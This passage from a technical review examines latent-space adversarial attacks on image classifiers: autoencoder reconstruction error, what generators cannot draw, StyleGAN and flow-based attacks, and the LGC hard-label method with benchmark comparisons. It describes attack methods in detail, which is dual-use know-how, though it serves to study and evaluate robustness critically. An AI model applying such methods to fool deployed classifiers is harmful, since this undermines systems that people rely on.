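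An experiment with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder gives a smaller figure. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained the encoder to resist attacks and left the decoder unchanged, so the range error stayed the same. PSNR on ImageNet rose from 23.53 to 24.48 dB. This gain, about 20% less squared error, came entirely from lower inversion error, and a better encoder might remove more. LPIPS became slightly worse, from 0.15 to 0.16.

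Even a well-trained encoder can miss the best code for a particular image, because it uses the same weights for all images and training maximises only the average similarity between images and their copies. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, instead argues that maximising this similarity means the encoder must already give the best code.

Attackers can get a better starting code by optimising the one an encoder produces. Many methods do this because GAN encoders are fast but generally less accurate than per-image optimisation, according to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022). Some also require the encoder to map the decoded image back to nearly the same code. This keeps the code in a region the encoder normally uses, where later changes are more likely to decode to a sensible image.

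Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, optimise the code for a latent diffusion model in a similar way. They also point out that DDIM inversion adds its own error because it assumes that the network's predictions at neighbouring noise levels are about equal, and the small discrepancies accumulate over the steps. They treat the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image as the best result such an inversion can reach.

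Correcting codes to reduce pixel error can worsen the perceptual quality of the copies, as Iyatomi found with an autoencoder built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. The best code therefore depends on which measure of distance the attacker wants to reduce.

### Blur and invented detail

An encoder that keeps fewer numbers than the image has must discard something, usually fine detail. Suppose a code records that a patch has black and white stripes one pixel wide, but not which colour comes first. A decoder trained on squared error does best by drawing the average of the two possibilities, a flat grey. If black is 0 and white is 1, every pixel is then wrong by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If the decoder drew stripes and guessed their order, it would be right half the time and wrong by 1 at every pixel the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5.

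The same holds for any set of images that share a code. The output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which blurs every detail that differs between them. A sharp image drawn at random from the set has twice the expected squared error as the average, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB.

To get sharp pictures, developers add perceptual and discriminator losses, as Rombach and colleagues did. A discriminator can easily recognise the flat grey patch as unnatural, so the decoder learns to draw stripes there, even when the code does not record where they belong. The copy looks sharper, but some of its detail is invented.

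*WithinVAE* (2026) shows that an autoencoder's reconstructions can be realistic but inaccurate. One version of its autoencoder has an rFID (the FID between a set of photographs and their reconstructions) of 0.46. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) gives 0.73 for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so WithinVAE's reconstructions are more realistic by this measure. But their PSNR is only 22.66 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 19 of the 255 steps.

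Text makes invented detail easy to see. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of a decoder that redraws the word "orange" as "orango". The wrong letter lowers PSNR by less than 0.5 dB. The team trained its own model without a discriminator, after finding that pixel and perceptual losses give sharp reconstructions if training is long enough.

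### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without an attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* measured reconstruction error on its own by passing 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at 256×256 pixels, through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the codes. The copies had an average PSNR of 25.98 dB, an SSIM of 0.8425, an LPIPS of 0.118 and an FID of 34.6. The classifiers mislabelled an average of 10.2% of them.

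The PSNR converts to a distance in three steps:

1. The mean squared error is 10^(−25.98/10), or about 0.0025.
2. Its square root, the typical error per value, is 0.050, or 12.8 of the 255 steps.
3. An image of this size has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 values, so the ℓ2 distance is 0.050 × √196,608, or about 22.

A pixel-space attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 cannot reach this distance, because changing every value by the full budget gives an ℓ2 length of only (8/255) × √196,608, or about 14. An unrestricted white-box attack needs a far smaller change, typically 1.3 steps in Guo, Frank and Weinberger's experiment. The autoencoder altered the photographs about ten times as much as that before any search began.

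These conversions are approximate because 25.98 dB is an average over images and PSNR is logarithmic. For example, two copies with PSNRs of 20 and 32 dB average 26 dB, which corresponds to an error of 12.8 steps, but their actual errors are 25.5 and 6.4 steps, which average 16. The real average error of the 1,000 copies is therefore at least 12.8 steps and probably somewhat larger. The error is likely to be much smaller for a photograph of clear sky than for one of gravel.

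A large pixel error does not always make an image look bad. The same paper's six pixel-space attacks on ResNet-50 had PSNRs of 25.0 to 27.0 dB, about the same as the autoencoder's unattacked copies. But their SSIM was only 0.69 to 0.76, and their LPIPS was 0.23 to 0.32, roughly two to three times that of the copies. The autoencoder's errors probably lie mostly in texture and along edges, where they disturb an image's visible structure less than added noise does.

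With the latent search on, the paper's default attack scored 22.26 dB, a squared error of about 0.0059. If the reconstruction error and the change made by the search are at right angles, the reconstruction error accounts for about 42% of that squared error.

### The conflict with a pixel budget

Suppose a benchmark requires every value of the final image to lie within 8/255 of the original. A copy with a typical error of 12.8 steps breaks this rule before the attack starts. Its average squared error is 12.8², or about 164, and values within the limit can contribute at most 8² = 64 of that. At least 60% of the squared error must therefore come from values already outside the limit.

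An ℓ∞ limit is especially hard to meet because a single value that changes too much violates it. If a decoder shifts the border between a black object and a white wall by one pixel, the values along that border change by almost 1. Zheng shows an attacked image that looks nearly unchanged even though its ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.82, more than 200 steps.

The attacker could clip every pixel value to within 8/255 of the photograph. The clipped image would meet the budget, but it would no longer be the decoder's output, and the clipping might undo the changes that fooled the classifier. Encoding and decoding the clipped image would bring it back to the decoder's range but add new reconstruction error. Iyatomi found that repeated encoding and decoding makes images steadily worse. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the second pass added 1.7 times the squared error that optimising the code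 could have removed from the first copy.

No fixed distance in the code corresponds to 8/255 in the image, so limiting the code does not solve the problem either. *Latent Transfer Attack* therefore uses a soft penalty that grows with the average amount by which pixel values exceed the budget. The penalty makes large changes less likely but does not rule them out. The paper's budget is 16/255, and any image within it has a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB. The attacked images average 22.26 dB, so at least some of them, and probably most, exceed the budget. This means their success rate is not directly comparable with that of a pixel-space attack that strictly enforces the same ε.

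An attacker can either drop the pixel limit and aim for an unrestricted adversarial example, or add only the decoded difference to the photograph, as Khine and colleagues do.

### Mistakes caused by the copy alone

A classifier may mislabel the reconstruction G(E(x₀)) because the copy has lost texture or gained incorrect detail. The attack may then count as a success even though the search contributed nothing, as can happen with the ring search of Zhao and colleagues.

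Reconstruction error distorts the measured success rate more when the attack is weak. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, classifiers mislabelled 10.2% of the unattacked copies and 89.9% of the images after the default attack. If every copy that was already wrong stayed wrong, the search changed the label of 88.8% of the others, so correcting for the baseline hardly changes the result. For an attack with a 20% success rate, the same baseline would account for about half of the apparent successes. The decoder may be responsible for less than the full 10.2%, because the classifiers may also have mislabelled some of the original photographs.

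Zheng builds the correction into the measurement. The baseline is the classifier's accuracy on unattacked copies, A₀, and the attack's effect is the relative drop from it:

(A₀ − A) / A₀

where A is the accuracy after the attack. This separates the search from the reconstruction, and it gives the same 88.8% in the example above.

Zheng treats similarity in the same way. The score for a latent attack counts only the fall in SSIM below that of the unattacked copies, while the score for a pixel-space attack counts the whole fall below 1. On this scale, the latent attacks scored roughly 7 to 10 times as high as PGD against the same classifiers, though Zheng concedes that the comparison is not fair. Subtracting the baseline makes sense for measuring the effect of the search, but not for measuring fidelity, because a person who compares the attacked image with the photograph also sees the reconstruction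 error.

Another approach is to attack only photographs whose copies keep the correct label, as Na and colleagues did. This removes the false successes but biases the sample towards photographs that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately. Even these copies may lie closer to a decision boundary than the originals, which would make the search easier. Comparing the classifier's logits for each photograph and its copy could reveal this.

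### Reconstruction scores of current autoencoders

Stable Diffusion's first autoencoder dates from 2022, and many newer ones copy images much more accurately. The Qwen team compared 23 autoencoders on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. The table shows some of the average PSNRs, converted in the same way as before.

| Autoencoder | PSNR | SSIM | Typical error (of 255 steps) | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
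| RAE-DINOv2-B | 19.24 dB | 0.50 | 27.8 | 48.4 |
| DC-AE (Sana) | 24.82 dB | 0.69 | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| VA-VAE | 27.75 dB | 0.80 | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Wan2.1 | 31.29 dB | 0.89 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32.84 dB | 0.92 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 34.34 dB | 0.94 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 (f16c128) | 35.90 dB | 0.95 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

A PSNR of 30.1 dB corresponds to a typical error of 8/255, and 13 of the 23 autoencoders have a higher PSNR. Their reconstruction error is within the maximum ℓ2 length of an 8/255 attack, although individual values can still exceed the ℓ∞ limit. None of the 23 reaches 36.1 dB, the equivalent of 4/255. Even the best alters a photograph about three times as much as Guo, Frank and Weinberger's unrestricted attack did.

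A small autoencoder can be nearly as accurate as a larger one. *LoopVAE* (2026) reports 32.54 dB for a model with 29 million parameters and 32.80 dB for FLUX's autoencoder, which has 84 million.

Newer autoencoders are not always more faithful, because developers also want codes that a diffusion model can learn easily. RAE-DINOv2-B has the lowest PSNR of the 23 autoencoders, although its code contains as many numbers as the image. But when the Qwen team trained a diffusion model on each code, the one using RAE-DINOv2-B had an FID of 6.64, better than the 25.41 of the one using FLUX.1-dev. An attacker who wants to preserve a photograph may therefore need a different autoencoder from the one that works best for generating images.

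Scores from different papers are hard to combine. For Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on ImageNet, *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports 25.65 dB and Lee and colleagues report 23.53 dB. The lower score means over 60% more squared error. Differences in model version, resizing and cropping could all contribute. FID varies even more, partly because it tends to be higher when researchers compute it from fewer images. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports 34.6 from 1,000 images, while Lee and colleagues report 3.71 from 50,000.

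The minimum reconstruction error also depends on the image. In the Qwen team's tests, FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder had a PSNR of 38.14 dB on high-resolution portraits, 32.84 dB on ImageNet photographs and 26.24 dB on small crops of documents. Its typical error was therefore about 3 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale for the portraits and 12 for the documents. The error on documents was nearly as large as that of Stable Diffusion's older autoencoder on ordinary photographs.

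## What a generator cannot draw, and the effect of a larger latent space

A latent-space attack can find only images that its generator G can produce. This excludes many ordinary photographs, because a generator can omit whole kinds of object and still draw convincing pictures. A larger latent space lets G produce more photographs, but also more images that look nothing like photographs.

### Missing objects

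Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for content that GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms or churches leave out of their images. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, compared how much area each kind covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures, and combined the differences into a distance similar to FID. For bedrooms, this distance was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, against about 6 between two random samples of real bedrooms. StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

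These totals do not show what a generator does to a particular photograph, whose copy may also contain inversion error from a poorly chosen code. To rule that out, Bau and colleagues divided the generator into early layers g and later layers G_f, so that G(z) = G_f(g(z)). Every image that G can draw is also in the range of G_f:

range(G) ⊂ range(G_f)

The search optimized the input to G_f, which is easier than optimizing the code. If no input to G_f produces an image, no code can produce it either. The search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a large difference between a real photograph and its reconstruction probably comes from the generator rather than the search.

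Large human figures and fences were missing entirely from reconstructions of church photographs, rather than blurred or badly drawn. A bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Such omissions restrict which photographs an attacker can use. If G removes the pedestrian from a street scene, a classifier that reports an empty street is right about the decoded copy. Omissions also hide some of the classifier's mistakes. A classifier might mistake churches for prisons whenever there is a fence in front, but a search through the images of a generator that never draws fences would not find this mistake.

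A generator trained only on faces is a more extreme case, because codes like those used in its training decode only to faces. An attack on a photograph of a truck therefore has no suitable starting point. Such a generator can also leave out details of a face, such as the glasses and beard in the example from Asim and colleagues. Generator quality also limited the attack of Stutz, Hein and Schiele on CelebA, where ten-number codes were too short to describe everything that varies between portraits.

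### Codes that training rarely supplied

A generator trains on codes drawn from a fixed distribution, called the prior. To get better pictures, people often truncate the prior by discarding codes far from its centre. The remaining codes decode to less varied pictures, so an attack restricted to them searches a less varied set. But an unrestricted attack can move to codes that rarely or never appeared in training.

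Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, tried a compromise. They shrink the code z towards the centre by a fraction d and then search for a small change Δz:

z′ = (1 − d)z + Δz

On CelebA, with codes of 511 numbers, about half of the smallest successful changes left visible artifacts when d was 0.11. The pictures looked better when d was 0.29, but more shrinking also makes each face more average and so less like its photograph.

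The artifacts appeared even though the altered codes were more probable under the prior than the originals. Restricting an attack to probable codes therefore does not stop it from finding ones that the generator draws badly. Random sampling may seldom produce such codes, but an attack searches for images that the classifier gets wrong, and a badly drawn face is easier to misclassify.

### Gaps between kinds of image

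Natural images may fall into separate groups with no natural images in between, as handwritten 0s and 1s mostly do. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that a continuous generator cannot reproduce these gaps if its prior has fewer separate parts than the data. The proof assumes that the gaps are large compared with the noise in the data.

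The high-density part of a single bell curve is one connected region, so a path within it connects any two codes. A continuous generator turns this path into a gradual sequence of images. If the sequence starts with a 0 and ends with a 1, it must pass through images that are neither. The generator can avoid them only by leaving out either the 0s or the 1s.

Jang and colleagues tested this on three two-dimensional patterns of points, such as a pair of interlocking half-circles. When the prior had one bell curve fewer than the pattern had groups, the generator produced points in the gaps. The researchers also moved points slightly off each pattern and used the generator to move them back, as some defences do with attacked images. With one bell curve per group, the average error was between 23% and 29% of the error with one fewer. Part of this gain probably came from better starting points,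 since the version with the extra bell curve began a search in every group.

In-between pictures are easy successes for an attacker, but their correct labels are doubtful. Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a separate generator for each class, which removes the paths from one digit to another, but a single class can have gaps too. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, and a generator trained on 7s may also draw half a crossbar. Jang and colleagues did not experiment with images, so it is unclear how often an attack would find such pictures.

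### Why a failed attack does not show robustness

A failed latent-space attack shows only that one search found no mistake among the images it could reach. The classifier may still fail on ordinary photographs that the generator cannot draw, or on images with a little pixel noise. The search may also have missed mistakes within the generator's range. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that an imprecise search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. They used up to 12 restarts to reduce this problem.

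They also found that robustness to latent changes is a poor predictor of robustness to pixel changes. They trained one classifier on ordinary CelebA faces and another on faces with visible random noise. Fooling the noise-trained classifier took a pixel change about 3.5 times as large, but a slightly smaller latent change (0.084 instead of 0.091, with d at 0.29). Across their face and scene classifiers, latent robustness rose with ordinary accuracy but not with pixel robustness. The latent changes that fooled noise-trained classifiers did alter the pictures more, but the distances in latent space did not reflect this.

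### What more dimensions change

In latent-space attacks, reconstruction error usually falls as the attacker's search freedom rises. A common description of these attacks omits this and says only that the attacker gives up search freedom in exchange for natural-looking images.

If a larger generator can draw everything a smaller one can, and more, its best copy of a photograph is at least as close to the original as the smaller generator's. At any image both can draw, the larger generator also allows every direction of change that the smaller one does, so the share α of the classifier's gradient that the attack can use cannot fall. In a linear model, the shortest successful change is proportional to 1/α, so it cannot get longer. Both benefits come from the extra images, which need not look natural.

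Autoencoders trained separately follow this pattern only loosely. Stable Diffusion's first autoencoder stores 4 numbers per grid cell, and FLUX.1's stores 16. FLUX.1's reconstructions have a PSNR roughly 7 dB higher, and the estimated factor by which the shortest attack lengthens, √(n/k), falls from about 7 to 3.5. The extra numbers tend to hold fine detail that is hard for a diffusion model to predict, so generated pictures can get worse even as reconstructions improve.

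Reconstruction accuracy depends on what the encoder learns to store as well as on the size of its code. RAE-DINOv2-B had a code as large as the image, but it was the least accurate autoencoder in the Qwen team's comparison.

### StyleGAN's W and W+ spaces

StyleGAN allows a more direct comparison, because an attacker can use the same generator with a small code or a large one. Its first network turns a random code into a style code of 512 numbers, and each layer of the generator receives a copy. W is the set of style codes this network can output. In the larger space, W+, each layer can have a different style code. A generator for 1024×1024 images takes 18 style codes, the same number that Latent-HSJA uses. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that researchers use the name W+ loosely. Some require every layer's code to be in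 W, while others also allow codes outside it.

Many photographs have no accurate copy in W, whereas earlier work that Tov and colleagues cite found a code in W+ for any image. However, codes in W respond better to editing, and this conflict is known as the distortion–editability trade-off. In one demonstration, the researchers generated a car from a code in W, found a code in W+ for almost the same picture, and applied the same edits to both codes. Editing the W code gave better-looking cars, while editing the W+ code gave cars with warped shapes. Since the starting pictures looked alike, the difference came from the positions of their codes.

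A more accurate reconstruction can also look less realistic, even before any editing. In another example, the more accurate of two encoders matched the subject's shape and posture but warped its head.

An attack is also a kind of edit. A search in W+ starts from a more faithful copy and can vary 18 times as many numbers, but its steps are more likely to distort the picture, which may be another reason why some of Latent-HSJA's results were unusable. This evidence is indirect, because Tov and colleagues chose their edits rather than searching for a classifier's mistakes.

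The e4e encoder outputs one style code and an offset for each layer, and its training uses penalties to keep the offsets small and the resulting codes close to W. Its copies are slightly less accurate than those of encoders that use the larger space freely, but they are easier to edit. An attacker could apply similar penalties during a search.

The copy can also be improved without enlarging the code. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) combines the easy editing of W with highly accurate reconstruction. According to *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022), it does this by slightly altering the generator. Reconstruction error can therefore fall while the number of dimensions stays at 512. An attacker who used this method would have a better starting image but little or no extra freedom to search.

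### Changing an intermediate layer

A decoder also has many layers between its code and its pixels, and an attack can change the values in any of them. Čermák and Adam, in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, split a decoder into an early part D₁ and a later part D₂, and add a change p in between:

x′ = D₂(D₁(z₀) + p)

This is an ordinary latent-space attack if D₁ leaves its input unchanged, and a pixel-space attack if D₂ does. The search, like the Boundary Attack, starts from an image with the wrong label and moves towards the original.

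The researchers used BigBiGAN, a GAN with an encoder, to make an ImageNet classifier label animals as broccoli. Changes to BigBiGAN's first intermediate layer turned one bird completely black and made its background uniform. Changes to the second layer lengthened or thickened beaks and altered the texture of fur. Changes to the third produced something close to pixel noise. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

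On MNIST, they compared the ℓ2 size of their attack's changes with that of Carlini and Wagner's pixel-space attack. Their own attack needed changes 1.7 to 1.9 times as large against an ordinary network, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as large against two adversarially trained networks. This fits the earlier argument that confining the search is less of a handicap after adversarial training.

The attack also changed fewer pixels than Carlini and Wagner's method did against the ordinary network, 33% compared with 58% in targeted attacks. Against the network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the figures were almost equal, at 29% and 28%.

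In this method, moving to a later layer gives the attack more freedom to search but doesn't reduce reconstruction error, because the attack starts from the decoded copy and measures distance from it. Čermák and Adam acknowledge that they can attack only images the decoder can represent. Bau and colleagues split a generator in the same way to make more accurate copies. An attacker could combine the two methods by adjusting an intermediate layer first to match the photograph and then to fool the classifier.

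### Generators that can draw every image

A normalizing flow is an invertible generator like those of Asim and colleagues, with k = n and no reconstruction error apart from rounding. In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) used a flow to attack classifiers whose output probabilities they could see.

A flow's Jacobian J is square and invertible, so an attacker can produce any small image change δ by changing the code by J⁻¹δ. The generator no longer rules out any direction of image change, although its training still makes some changes easier to find than others.

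AdvFlow works as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards to find the photograph's code.
2. Draw 20 random changes to the code, decode the results and clip each image to within 8/255 of the photograph.
3. Submit the images to the classifier and shift the centre of the next batch towards the changes that worked best.

Suppose the random changes are independent in every coordinate of the code, with standard deviation σ. Before clipping, the resulting changes to the pixels have approximately the covariance matrix

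σ²JJᵀ

This matrix is generally not diagonal, so the changes to different pixels are related, whereas in NAttack, a pixel-space method with a similar search, they are independent. The clipping in step 2 is less of a problem than it would be with an ordinary decoder, because the clipped image is still in the flow's range.

Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated the attack using a flow with random weights to find out whether the structure came from training or from invertibility alone. They then trained three detectors to recognise attacked CIFAR-10 images. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

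| Detector | NAttack | Untrained flow | Trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |

The untrained flow produced noise-like changes that were even easier to detect than NAttack's, so the structure in the trained flow's changes came from training. The trained flow's advantage over NAttack was smaller on house numbers, where LID detected its images slightly more often than NAttack's. These detectors measure statistical differences, so their scores do not show how natural the pictures look to people.

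The preference for structured changes made ordinary networks harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, AdvFlow needed an average of 949 queries and NAttack needed 238, and both succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against three adversarially trained networks, AdvFlow succeeded slightly more often than NAttack (40% to 41%, compared with 37% to 39%) and needed less than half as many queries. The query averages cover only images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded.

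A flow can also encode photographs unlike those in its training set. When the researchers trained it on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, its success rate against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%. Large images are harder, because flows for them take a lot of computation. For ImageNet, the researchers ran the flow on 64×64 versions and enlarged the resulting changes, which would smooth even random noise.

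Even with an exact inverse, a small change to the code can cause a large change to the image. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, attacked an invertible CIFAR-10 classifier through its internal representation. One attack changed the representation by an ℓ2 distance of 0.06, compared with 24 for PGD, but changed the image about six times as much as PGD did. Some of the pictures looked very different from the originals. The network was trained to classify images, not to generate them, so its training did not specifically make similar codes decode to natural pictures. A flow trained on photographs should do better, but AdvFlow still uses the 8/255 limit to keep its results close to the original.

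## Adding only the decoded difference to the original image

A latent-space attack normally submits the decoded image G(z), which carries the decoder's reconstruction error with it. Khine and colleagues decode two codes instead, the altered code z and the photograph's own code E(x₀). They add the difference between the two decoded images to the photograph:

x = x₀ + G(z) − G(E(x₀))

They then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. They call the attack Latent Geometric Chords (LGC). A chord is a straight line between two points on a curve, and the difference G(z) − G(E(x₀)) joins two points on the curved set of images that the decoder can produce.

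### Why most of the error cancels

When z = E(x₀), the two decoded images are identical, so x equals the original photograph. A plain latent-space attack would instead output the decoded image, which differs from the photograph by the reconstruction error.

The decoder can still draw the change badly. Let x* be the altered picture as a perfect decoder would draw it. Then

x − x* = [G(z) − x*] − [G(E(x₀)) − x₀]

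The brackets contain the reconstruction errors of the altered and unaltered pictures, which cancel wherever the decoder makes the same error in both. If the decoder blurs the grass behind a dog in both pictures, the grass in x stays as sharp as in the photograph. But if the attack moves the dog's head, the fine fur detail that the decoder lost stays where the head used to be. The method should therefore work best for small changes.

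### Earlier uses of decoded differences

Photo editors faced the same problem years earlier. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Photo Editing with Introspective Adversarial Networks*, let a user edit a face by changing its code, and then transferred the edit to the original photograph. Their formula simplifies to

(1 − M) · x₀ + M · G(z)

The mask M is a smoothed map of how much the decoded image has changed, with values from 0 to 1. The result matches the photograph where nothing has changed and the decoded image where the change is large. This would remove the stray fur in the example above, but it brings back the reconstruction error in the edited areas. LGC has no mask and keeps the photograph's fine detail everywhere.

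*Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) compares several ways of blending a generated edit into a photograph. Its own method adapts the generator until the output matches the photograph outside the edited area. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) subtracts one reconstruction from another, but to show how much of an adversarial perturbation survives an autoencoder. AdvFlow came close to adding only a decoded difference on ImageNet, where it computed a change on a small version of the photograph and enlarged that change. Khine and colleagues build every image in a hard-label search from a decoded difference.

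### The semicircular search

LGC takes its search from CGBA, a hard-label attack in pixel space. Some earlier attacks move from the original photograph in a straight line along the estimated normal of the decision boundary. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, point out that this line can miss the wrong-label region if the region is narrow. CGBA searches along a semicircle instead:

1. Start from an image x_b on the boundary and estimate the normal there from random steps, as HopSkipJump does.
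2. Take the plane that contains the normal and the line from the original x₀ to x_b. In this plane, draw a semicircle with that line as its diameter, on the normal's side.
3. Test points on the arc at growing angles from the diameter (45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on) until one has the correct label.
4. Bisect the arc between that point and x_b to find where the label changes, and repeat from there.

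A point at angle ψ from the diameter is ‖x_b − x₀‖₂ · cos ψ from the original, so a boundary point found at 60° halves the perturbation. The arc runs from a misclassified image to the correctly classified original, so it must cross the boundary. Every point it passes through is closer to the original than x_b is.

When the boundary is flat, the semicircle meets it at the boundary point closest to the original in the plane. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that an angle drawn in a semicircle is always a right angle, so the line from the original to the new point meets the boundary at a right angle. An older attack, SurFree, uses the same semicircle but chooses its plane at random.

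In targeted attacks, the target region is often narrow and its boundary strongly curved, so the point where the arc crosses the boundary can be far from the closest boundary point. Reza and colleagues designed a variant, CGBA-H, for these attacks. It starts at half the angle between the diameter and the normal and keeps halving the angle until it finds a point with the target label. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 pairs of images, the median ℓ2 change after 10,000 queries was 9.5 for CGBA-H, 17.3 for CGBA and 17.7 for HopSkipJump.

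LGC and its variant LGC-H run these two searches on codes, with E(x₀) in place of the original image. They turn each candidate code into an image with the formula above and submit that image to the classifier. Each round shortens the change to the code, but the change to the image is no longer guaranteed to shrink and can grow, because a decoder can turn code changes of equal length into image changes of very different sizes.

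### Starting a targeted attack

A targeted search needs a starting image that already has the target label. Suppose the attacker encodes a photograph x_t of the target class. The formula then gives

x₀ + G(E(x_t)) − G(E(x₀)) = G(E(x_t)) + R, where R = x₀ − G(E(x₀))

R is the detail that the decoder lost from the source photograph, so traces of the source appear on top of the target. Khine and colleagues therefore subtract R from the target photograph before they encode it:

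z_t = E(clip(x_t − R))

If the autoencoder copied x_t − R perfectly, adding R back would give x_t exactly. But R consists of detail that the autoencoder has already failed to reproduce, so it will probably lose much of that detail again.

If the starting image still lacks the target label, LGC adjusts the image's code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. This requires class probabilities and a gradient, which a hard-label attacker can't get from the target classifier. The step fits the hard-label setting only if a substitute network supplies them. If they came from the target classifier, LGC used information in the runs with this step that a hard-label attack should not have.

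### Does the search space double?

Khine and colleagues argue that their formula expands the search space to as many as 2k dimensions. They consider the set of all differences between two decoded images:

C = {G(a) − G(b)}, for every pair of codes a and b

They assume that G is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the distance between two images is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their codes. They prove that C has a Hausdorff dimension, which extends the usual idea of dimension to irregular sets, of at most 2k. One step of the proof uses an inequality for products of sets that does not hold in general, but the result is correct. A pair of codes has 2k numbers, and the function that maps a pair to its decoded difference is also Lipschitz continuous, so C cannot have more than 2k dimensions.

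C does not always reach this upper bound. If G is linear, for example, its images form a flat space of at most k dimensions, and the differences between them lie in a space of the same dimension.

More importantly, LGC does not search all of C. For a given photograph, E(x₀) stays fixed and only z changes. The images within reach, before clipping, are

{c + G(z)}, where c = x₀ − G(E(x₀))

Since c is constant, this set is a shifted copy of the generator's image set, so it has at most k dimensions, even after clipping.

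For example, suppose a generator with k = 1 produces the points of a circle with radius 1. The differences between all pairs of points fill a two-dimensional disc with radius 2, but if one point of each pair stays fixed, the differences form only a one-dimensional circle. An attacker could search more of C by varying both codes and adding G(a) − G(b) to the photograph, but LGC does not do this.

LGC shifts the generator's set of images so that it includes the original photograph, which the unshifted set usually misses by at least the range error. This lets the search make its total change as small as the classifier allows, but only within at most k directions. In a linear model, the shortest successful change is therefore still 1/α times as long as in an unrestricted search, where α is the share of the classifier's gradient that lies in those directions.

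The shift also usually takes the result off the generator's manifold, because x contains details of the photograph that G cannot reproduce. The generator's training therefore does not ensure that an LGC image looks natural.

In the main experiments, k was large anyway. The autoencoder is modelled on the VGG-16 classifier and comes from Horizon2333's public repository, *Auto-Encoder trained on ImageNet*. It encodes a 224×224 image as a 7×7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell, or 25,088 numbers. That is one sixth of n, so the formula for random directions predicts a change only √6, or about 2.4, times as long as in an unrestricted search. Unlike a VAE, the autoencoder has no rule for which codes are likely, so there is little reason to expect every code change to correspond to a meaningful change in the picture.

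### Results on ImageNet and Places365

Khine and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers and two classifiers for Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. For each classifier, they used 200 correctly classified images in the untargeted test and 200 pairs in the targeted one. The table shows averages after 10,000 queries for two of the ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

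| Test | Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.936 | 0.082 | 4.7 |
| | CGBA | 0.892 | 0.147 | 9.5 |
| | LGC | 0.997 | 0.015 | 2.4 |
| ViT, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.940 | 0.081 | 4.6 |
| | CGBA | 0.993 | 0.019 | 1.7 |
| | LGC | 0.996 | 0.010 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.726 | 0.290 | 21.6 |
| | CGBA-H | 0.634 | 0.422 | 50.4 |
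| | LGC | 0.960 | 0.075 | 12.8 |
| ViT, targeted | HopSkipJump | 0.847 | 0.172 | 10.7 |
| | CGBA-H | 0.896 | 0.158 | 12.9 |
| | LGC | 0.988 | 0.029 | 6.3 |

LGC has the best SSIM and LPIPS in all four tests. In the untargeted tests, its advantage is largest with few queries. On ResNet-50, its SSIM is 0.977 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.682 for CGBA. In the targeted attack on ResNet-50, its lead over the next-best method is smallest after 1,000 queries (0.701 to 0.506) and wider after 5,000 (0.906 to 0.581).

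The ℓ2 results are more mixed. In the untargeted attack on the ViT, CGBA's average change was 1.711 and LGC's was 3.104, although LGC's images scored slightly better on SSIM and LPIPS. On VGG-16, HopSkipJump (2.55) and another hard-label attack, Sign-OPT (2.29), also made smaller untargeted changes than LGC (3.08). In the targeted attack on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's change after 1,000 queries was 61.9 and LGC's was 65.9. A change of 65.9 is about 43 of the 255 steps per pixel value, so neither attack's images were close to the source photograph at that stage.

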